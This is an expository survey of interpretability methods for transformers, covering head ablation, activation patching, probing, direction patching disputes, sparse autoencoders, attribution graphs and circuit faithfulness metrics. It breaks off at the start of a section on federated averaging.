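### Switching off a head

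Head ablation takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record a score, such as the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Run it again, but replace the chosen head's output with a substitute. The model computes everything after that head from the altered vector.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one. The difference is the head's causal importance for this task.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text. Zeros are the simplest choice, but later layers may never have received such an input in training. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that mean ablation makes this less likely.

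The substitute can change the result considerably, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show. They compare pairs of prompts, one with a true statement and one with a false version of it. Suppose a component has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. A substitute value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two values (2) and $\Delta$ is the false statement's value minus the true one's (−2). Leaving the component at 3 gives a dose of 1. The midpoint gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and a value of 1 gives −1, which reverses it. Zero ablation gives −2, so it pushes the component further than swapping in its value from the false statement would. If the average over the dataset is 1.5, mean ablation gives −0.5. Two researchers could both say they had removed this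 component after running quite different experiments.

Attention masking changes a head's weights instead of its output. Setting a token's score to a large negative number before the softmax gives the token a weight of almost zero, and the other tokens share the rest. But this doesn't work for all tokens at once, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If every score is −10,000, every token gets the same weight. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes replacing all of a head's scores with a large negative constant so that its weights approach zero. Taken literally, this would make the head output a plain average of the value vectors.

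*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) deliberately uses equal weights to remove the head's attention's dependence on the text. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and setting the head's output to zero.

### Patching from one prompt into another

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a related prompt. Take the clean prompt "Aunt Sally made tea. I thanked Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally", and the corrupted prompt "Aunt Molly made tea. I thanked Aunt", which it continues with "Molly". The measure $D$ is the model's score for "Sally" minus its score for "Molly", before the softmax. The experiment takes three runs:

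1. Run the clean prompt, record $D$ and save the chosen head's output at the last "Aunt".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record $D$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert the saved output at the last "Aunt". Let the model finish and record $D$.

The patching effect is the share of the difference that the inserted output restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

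Here are invented results for two heads.

| Run | Weight on the name | D | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | | −4.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head A's clean output | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted, with head B's clean output | 0.9 | −3.6 | 0.05 |

Head B puts three times as much attention weight on the name as head A does, but inserting head B's output hardly changes the answer. Inserting head A's output restores three quarters of the difference.

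The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. A head that only signals that a name should come next has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect even if the model needs it. The results also depend on the direction of patching. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Sally", inserting one head's clean output into the corrupted run will reveal that head. Inserting one head's corrupted output into the clean run may reveal neither, because the other head still works.

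### Large weights with small effects

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, used patching on a small transformer that sorts elliptic curves, a type of equation in number theory, into two classes. The model takes a list of 128 numbers for each curve and classifies about 99% of curves correctly. Konda took 200 pairs of curves from different classes, replaced the vector at one position at a time and averaged the effects. The table compares some of these average effects with the weights of one first-layer head.

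| Position in the list | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects are prime, although only 31 of the 128 positions are. But position 31 has the largest effect and receives almost no attention, while position 11 has the largest attention weight and isn't among those ten. Konda concludes that attention correctly shows that prime positions matter, but not which ones.

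The comparison has weaknesses. The weights come from a single head, and another head may put more weight on position 31. The effects are also small (the largest restores 3.4% of the difference), and Konda gives no error margins. Finally, the numbers in the list depend on each other. Apart from scaling, the number at position 22 is the product of those at positions 2 and 11. Ten other positions in the list are multiples of 11 but only three others are multiples of 31, so more information about position 11 may survive when Konda patches only that position. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model attends much less to positions that aren't prime.

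Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, examined weights that select layers rather than words. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a running total. Javadov's model instead combines the vectors from earlier layers using softmax weights that it computes for each input. Javadov grouped the earlier layers into four sources, set one source's weights to zero, rescaled the others, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell on 200 lookup questions. The table shows this drop separately for the inputs to the attention parts and to the feed-forward parts.

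| Source | Weight, attention | Cost, attention | Weight, feed-forward | Cost, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Latest finished block of layers | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward parts, the current block has more than twice the weight of the embeddings, but removing it does only a fifth as much damage. Javadov describes a sharp dissociation between weight and causal importance, which is right about the size of the effects, but the rankings agree better than this suggests. In both parts of the model, ranking the four sources by weight gives the same order as ranking them by the damage from removing them, except that the top two are swapped. Averaging over layers may also hide some of the agreement, since nearly all of the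 damage from removing the embeddings comes from the first third of the layers, where their weight may be larger.

Javadov also ran an ordinary model through the same software, which assigned it weights from a fixed formula. The current block received about 0.84 for every input. These weights looked like a routing pattern, but the model had not learned them.

Dangal and Shakya raised attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% to test whether this would help the model retain earlier context, as it should if such tokens relay information along a sentence. Their measure of retention improved only in OPT and only at short distances, by an average of 1.6 percentage points between 10 and 30 tokens. Between 40 and 90 tokens it worsened by 0.3 points. In the larger LLaMA model it worsened by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two runs.

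They also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main evidence suggests the opposite. At 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, against 58.5% for the smaller LLaMA model. Attention had faded by 81.7% in OPT and 89.7% in LLaMA, so the model with less fading did better, as one would expect if attention mattered.

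Attention can also make a mechanism seem to work when it does nothing. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) added a learned bias to a pretrained model to steer its attention towards relevant concepts. Relevant concepts received 2.76 times as much attention as distracting ones, but the ratio was the same with the bias switched off. The bias was about 10,000 times smaller than the attention scores, and it changed none of the model's answers.

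### Induction heads

Some heads do what their attention pattern suggests. The best-known are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D E A B", an induction head at the second "B" attends to the first "C", the token that followed "B" last time, and raises the probability of "C".

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds such heads by giving the model a list of $N$ tokens twice and averaging the weight on the token that comes next in the first copy:

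$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1}$$

Here $t$ counts positions within the list, and $a_{ij}$ is the head's weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A perfect induction head scores 1. The score uses only attention weights, so ablation can independently test whether high-scoring heads matter.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads are necessary as a group for this task.

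A high induction score is limited evidence of how much a single head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models. In Pythia-70M, removing the top-scoring head lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Models with higher scores also did not reliably gain more from context, since the correlation of 0.57 isn't significant with eight models.

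The result also depends on the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing induction heads did more to reduce the models' improvement in prediction from early to later tokens, while removing function-vector heads did more to impair learning from a few examples.

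Ablating a head in a trained model shows only that this model depends on it. Olsson and colleagues also studied models during training, in experiments described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Induction heads formed during a short period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same period. The researchers then changed the architecture to make induction easier. With this change, one-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This supports the claim that the heads caused the ability, which the timing alone could not establish.

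### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads attend to the part of a long text that contains the needed fact and help the model copy it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) identified these heads by their attention and masked them, and the models could no longer recall the planted facts. Masking the same number of random heads did not have this effect.

Similar results hold for a model that also processes images. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking the top 5% of retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B (58 heads) caused severe failures for both text and images. The heads detected at different text lengths overlapped only partly, but masking those found at 8,000 tokens still reduced image retrieval to 0.0% and text retrieval to 9.1% at 100,000 tokens or more. Perhaps the heads that appear at every length account for most of the retrieval.

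Researchers who choose heads and test them on the same prompts may pick some by luck, and intervening on heads in an important layer may do damage whatever those heads attend to. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) addresses both problems by choosing heads on one set of inputs, testing them on another, and comparing them with the same number of heads from the same layers. Intervening on the chosen heads still did more damage than intervening on the comparison heads.

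These experiments are strong evidence that attention can identify which heads are important for copying. Copying is also the task where we would most expect this to work, because the word a head attends to is the word the model has to produce. In sentiment classification, no word in the review is itself the answer, so knowing where a head attends doesn't show what it contributes to the prediction.

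### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, as the earlier examples with short value vectors showed. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both in four models that read several images at once. In the task, a question mentions a category, such as "zebra", that appears in only one of the images.

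Heads were first ranked by how often the zebra image received the most attention from the word "zebra". The best head in each model picked the right image in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance. On a separate benchmark with ten images, a single head did so in 79% to 84% of cases, compared with 57% to 75% for three dedicated image-search models. Attention in these heads is clearly informative about which image the question concerns.

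For the second ranking, Park and colleagues trained a small network on each head's output to identify the right image. The top-100 lists from the two rankings shared only 35 to 47 heads. When the researchers switched off different groups of heads, those on both lists had the most consistent effect on the answers. The effect of switching off heads on only one list differed less consistently from the effect of switching off random heads.

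Part of the mismatch may come from the tests. The output test required picking one image out of 1,200, which is much harder than choosing among the few in a prompt. Still, the ablations support using attention to find candidate heads and then checking their outputs before claiming that the heads matter.

One head can also have several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had studied for its role in measuring line length. On ordinary text, the head also connects the two halves of long words and the two parts of years. When tested on a fixed prompt with different years, it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from its patterns on ordinary text. A label based on one task may therefore describe only a small part of what a head does.

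### Other heads that make up for the loss

In 2019, Michel and colleagues switched off BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recounts. But removing a head can have little effect because another head makes up for the loss.

The best-known example of this is in GPT-2 Small, which should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few heads copy the name, and when researchers remove them, backup heads copy it instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation can find eight known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup above an ordinary head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the rest by how much their importance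 had grown, raised this to 94%.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures the compensation, called self-repair, with an approximate formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{DE} + \text{self-repair}$$

A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount it adds directly to the score. If a head's DE is 2 but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.5, self-repair is the difference, 1.5, and ablation alone would miss three quarters of the DE.

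Ahmad and colleagues argue that the other components mostly keep doing what they did before the damage, rather than reacting to it as the word "repair" suggests. For example, one head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Without the heads that promote "Mary", this head has less to suppress, so it lowers the score of "Mary" by a smaller amount and the score falls less than expected.

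To test this, they gradually weakened the one or two neurons that mattered most when four larger models judged statements as true or false. They then measured how much other components contributed at each dose $\lambda$:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A backup that switches on at some threshold would put a bend in the plot of contribution against dose, while constant opposition gives a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested showed the same straight-line pattern, all with negative slopes.

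This makes existing opposition a plausible explanation for much self-repair. But the 81 components were chosen for their connection to words about truth, and the evidence about attention heads comes from only seven heads in one circuit. Whichever explanation is right, a small effect from removing one head doesn't show that the head did little in the original run.

### Why a head attends where it does

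Even a head that passes every ablation test leaves open why it attended to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work this out for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first use a separate network to write each hidden vector as a sum of features, directions that tend to be active for a recognisable topic, such as names of aunts and uncles. The attention score before the softmax multiplies the vector at the query position by the vector at the key position, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

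$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{a,b} u_a\, v_b\, \big(f_a^\top W_{QK}\, f_b\big) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $f_a$ and $f_b$ are features, $u_a$ and $v_b$ are their strengths at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the score high.

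Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". A heat map would show attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but not why it occurs. The largest terms in the attention scores show that the relevant heads give high scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

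They had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This fits the idea that later heads had been making up for the change.

Attention to the same word can also support opposite answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. An average over all heads could highlight "banana" in both cases and hide which group was attending to it. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries moved the attention to "banana" from the first group of heads to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

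These interventions are strong evidence for the chosen examples, but the method explains only a token's score, and its weight also depends on the scores of all other tokens. If a competing token's score rises, the weight on "Sally" falls even though nothing in the sum for "Sally" has changed. The remainder can also hide important steps. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model determined which option was correct.

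Tracing can also reveal that a head attends to a word's position because of information an earlier head added there, rather than because of the word itself. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a", and the later head tends to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

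## Whether hidden activations show what a model uses

In the Zambia example, the vector at the word "a" contained information about a country, and a later head's attention depended on it. Hidden vectors contain a lot of information like this, much of which may never affect the output. A researcher who finds a topic or a grammatical category in an activation therefore still has to find out whether the output depended on it, just as the reader of a heat map does with attention weights.

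### What a probe can establish

Researchers usually look for information in activations by training a linear probe. They collect hidden vectors from a trained model, label each one with a property such as the word's part of speech, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on new text, the vectors contain the property in a form that a linear calculation can extract.

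The film-review classifier shows why this isn't enough. With $\theta$ = (1, 1), its output layer adds the two numbers in the vector it receives. Suppose the first number is larger for horror films and the second is larger for comedies. A probe that subtracts one from the other identifies the genre every time. But the output doesn't depend on the genre. A horror film with the vector (3, 1) and a comedy with the vector (1, 3) get the same prediction, because both vectors sum to 4.

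A probe can also succeed by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Control tasks make it safer to claim that information is present, but they don't test whether the model uses it.

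### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They removed a property from BERT's hidden vectors and measured how well the model still predicted words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Set the directions that the probe relies on to zero. For a single direction $w$, the new vector is $h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$.
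3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat, until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the final vectors to the model's word-prediction layer.

In the film example, the genre direction is (1, −1), and removing it turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). The genre information is gone, but the sum is still 4, so the prediction stays the same.

Removing many directions would damage any vector, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

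| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
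| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Information about parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing it from the activations did far more damage than removing random directions. Information about phrase boundaries didn't matter, even though a probe could find the boundaries with over 83% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find.

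Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. The evidence is weak, because removing 738 random directions alone lowers accuracy to 12.3%. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% or more for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal probably took out other information too.

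In these experiments, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 4.7%, the same as removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries therefore holds at most for visible words in the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used these boundaries. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

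### The dispute over patching a direction

Instead of removing a property, one can try to change its value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to do this, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with an intermediate variable such as "which name came first". Training then looks for a direction $v$ in the activations that behaves like this variable. Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation, but this method replaces only the part along $v$ (a vector of length 1):

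$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is not connected to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third passes the input on.

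For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third unit still has the value 1. The patch took a difference in the first unit, which can't affect the output, and moved part of it into the second unit, which the network never normally uses.

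Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it had to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They trained one direction in a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

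| What they patched | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part is the component that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Removing it eliminated most of the feed-forward patch's effect but only slightly weakened the residual-stream patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard only the residual-stream direction as faithful.

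Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The reply's authors include all five researchers who proposed distributed alignment search. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, not as a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this strength would together change the answer. That is a fair defence of the measure, but a researcher who looked only at changed answers would not have been misled here.

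Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the copying network, they take the direction of the third unit, remove its disconnected part and patch along what remains. The output is 1.8 instead of 5 because they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. Under the patching formula of Makelov and colleagues, which uses a vector of length 1, the output is 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

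Their strongest objection is that, in another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply force one answer and fail on every other fact.

The deeper disagreement is about what a successful patch means. Wu and colleagues say that there is more than one way to describe how the network copies its input, and that these patches reveal facts about its geometry. Makelov and colleagues accept that the roles of the three units depend partly on how the network is described, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges those roles. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Makelov and colleagues' warning holds if the question is what the original output depended on, because a patch can open a path that the original run didn't use.

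Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) extend the problem from single directions to arbitrary transformations of the activations in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, untrained, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the "Mary" and "John" task. The transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A high score is therefore informative only if the search was restricted, for example to linear directions, and that restriction is an assumption about how the model stores information.

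### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and alignment searches require someone to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list. It is a small network, trained separately on the activations of a finished model, that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the input. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$, but training penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

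The basic training goal is to reconstruct the activation with few features. It doesn't take the model's output into account, so a strong feature can have no effect on that output. In the film-review classifier, a feature with direction (1, −1) and strength 10 adds 10 − 10 = 0 to the score, while a weaker one with direction (1, 1) and strength 0.5 adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Wu and colleagues cite a similar result for single neurons in a real model, GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues found that neurons whose activity correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no causal effect on tasks that used the concept.

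Intervention tests of sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Kamath and colleagues removed a feature for aunts and uncles, and the model's answer changed as expected, which is good evidence that the model uses that feature. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched trained autoencoders on causal editing tests. If that result holds up, passing those tests is weak evidence that training found the variables the model uses. Guide Labs has an interest in the matter because it promotes an alternative.

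That alternative builds named concepts into the model, just before the output layer. The score for a word $y$ is then an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. The concepts are part of the calculation, so they can't be mere descriptions of it. Their labels may still be wrong or incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender.

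### Attribution graphs and their remainder

Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to trace how features affect each other. They train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that calculates with sparse features. Then, for one prompt, they graph how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. According to *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation at their original values, so the effects between features are linear and easy to add up.

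The substitute only approximates the real activations, so the graph includes error nodes that represent the difference between the two. For example, if two features add 2.0 and 1.0 to the score for "Sally" and the error nodes add 1.5, a third of the total of 4.5 is unexplained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly claims only that the graphs partially reveal the steps behind an output.

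To check a graph, a researcher can change a feature in the model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* supports this. If the graph shows a feature adding 2.0 to a score, switching that feature off should lower the score by about 2.0. The actual drop may differ because the graph is calculated with attention held fixed, while the model's attention can shift after the change.

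Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they also can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Kamath and colleagues tried to fill this gap. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a secondhand summary, reports that the graphs give satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts and that features which suppress an output are hard to interpret. If the 25% figure is right, published examples of clear graphs aren't typical.

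### Circuits, sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The components may be heads, feed-forward networks, features or the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient if ablating everything else preserves the behaviour, and necessary if ablating the circuit removes it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) distinguish four tests that use a clean prompt and a corrupted one with a different answer.

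| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Performance disappears |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | Performance remains |
| Corrupted | Insert the circuit's clean activations | Performance returns |
| Corrupted | Insert clean activations everywhere else | Performance stays poor |

The second and third rows both test sufficiency, but the second is stricter. In the third, the inserted activations can also influence the output through connections outside the circuit.

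A circuit can pass a sufficiency test even though the full model doesn't use it. Suppose head A normally adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and head B is a backup that adds whatever A fails to provide, up to 4.

| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose attention head A produces a score of 4, and head B is a backup that contributes only when A is ablated. Testing whether B alone is sufficient means ablating A, which activates B and keeps the score at 4. B therefore passes, although it contributed nothing in the original run. B would fail a necessity test, since ablating it changes nothing, but A would fail too, because B would replace it. Only the heads' contributions in the unaltered run show that the answer came from A. This can happen in practice, since GPT-2 Small has backup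 heads.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues examined the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for the "Mary" and "John" task. The standard score compares the model's preference for the right name with and without the ablation:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100\%$$

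where $M$ is the full model and $F$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. With other reasonable choices, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating at every word position.

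The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's preference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 2.0 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 73%, but averaging the two percentages (50% and 1,000%) gives 525%. In GPT-2, the scores on some prompts were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore score well on average while fitting few individual prompts.

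Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things, not because of error. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because its weights were compiled from a program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every text. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros removes the position information. As a result, the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when activations are swapped between texts. Once the researchers defined the correct circuit to match the ablation, three automatic search methods all recovered it perfectly.

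Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 tests both how the model determines that a name should come next and how it determines which name, while mean ablation holds the first fixed and tests only the second. The choice between dividing averages and averaging percentages can't be justified this way, because it doesn't correspond to any difference in the model.

### Learning which components matter

Testing components one at a time misses combinations, and testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn a score $s_i$ for every component by gradient descent. Each training step has three parts:

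1. Pick a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into shares $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, choosing $c$ so that the shares add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component set to $\alpha_i$ times its normal output plus $(1 - \alpha_i)$ times its output on a contrasting prompt. Adjust the scores to favour the original answer.

With scores of 2, 0 and −1 and $k$ = 1, the shares are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. With $k$ = 2, they are about 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. Because $k$ changes at every step, the method learns one ranking that should work for circuits of any size. It also ablates many components at once, so it can account for some combinations that single ablations miss.

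Arora and colleagues report an average score of 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, against 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the model and takes the area under the curve. A method whose circuits exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because they leave out components that suppress it. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote an answer, but they don't faithfully reproduce the full model's calculation.

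Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can rise far above 1 and that large circuits dominate the score. Their alternative measure counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their standard version beat Integrated Gradients for some kinds of component and scored slightly lower for others. The rankings transferred between related tasks, with the same two heads near the top for addition, subtraction and calculations with months. This suggests that the rankings aren't just fitted to one set of prompts.

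Backup components are still a problem when the ranking is learned. The training rewards components that are sufficient to produce the answer when others are ablated. In the example with heads A and B, keeping either one gives a score of 4, so the training doesn't favor ranking A, which produced the original answer, above B, which added nothing to it.

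## What uneven client data does inside a federated model

The networks in the earlier experiments learned from data held in one place. Hospitals and phone users often can't share their data, but they can train one model together. In federated training, each participant (a client) keeps its data and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them. Clients rarely have the same mix of data, so they may learn to recognise the same thing with different heads or features. The shared model is then an average of networks that work differently inside, so an explanation that fits one client's network may not fit the shared model.

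### Averaging models that trained apart

The standard method is FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, describe it as a loop of three steps:

1. The server sends its current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps.
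3. The clients send their models back, and the server averages the parameters.

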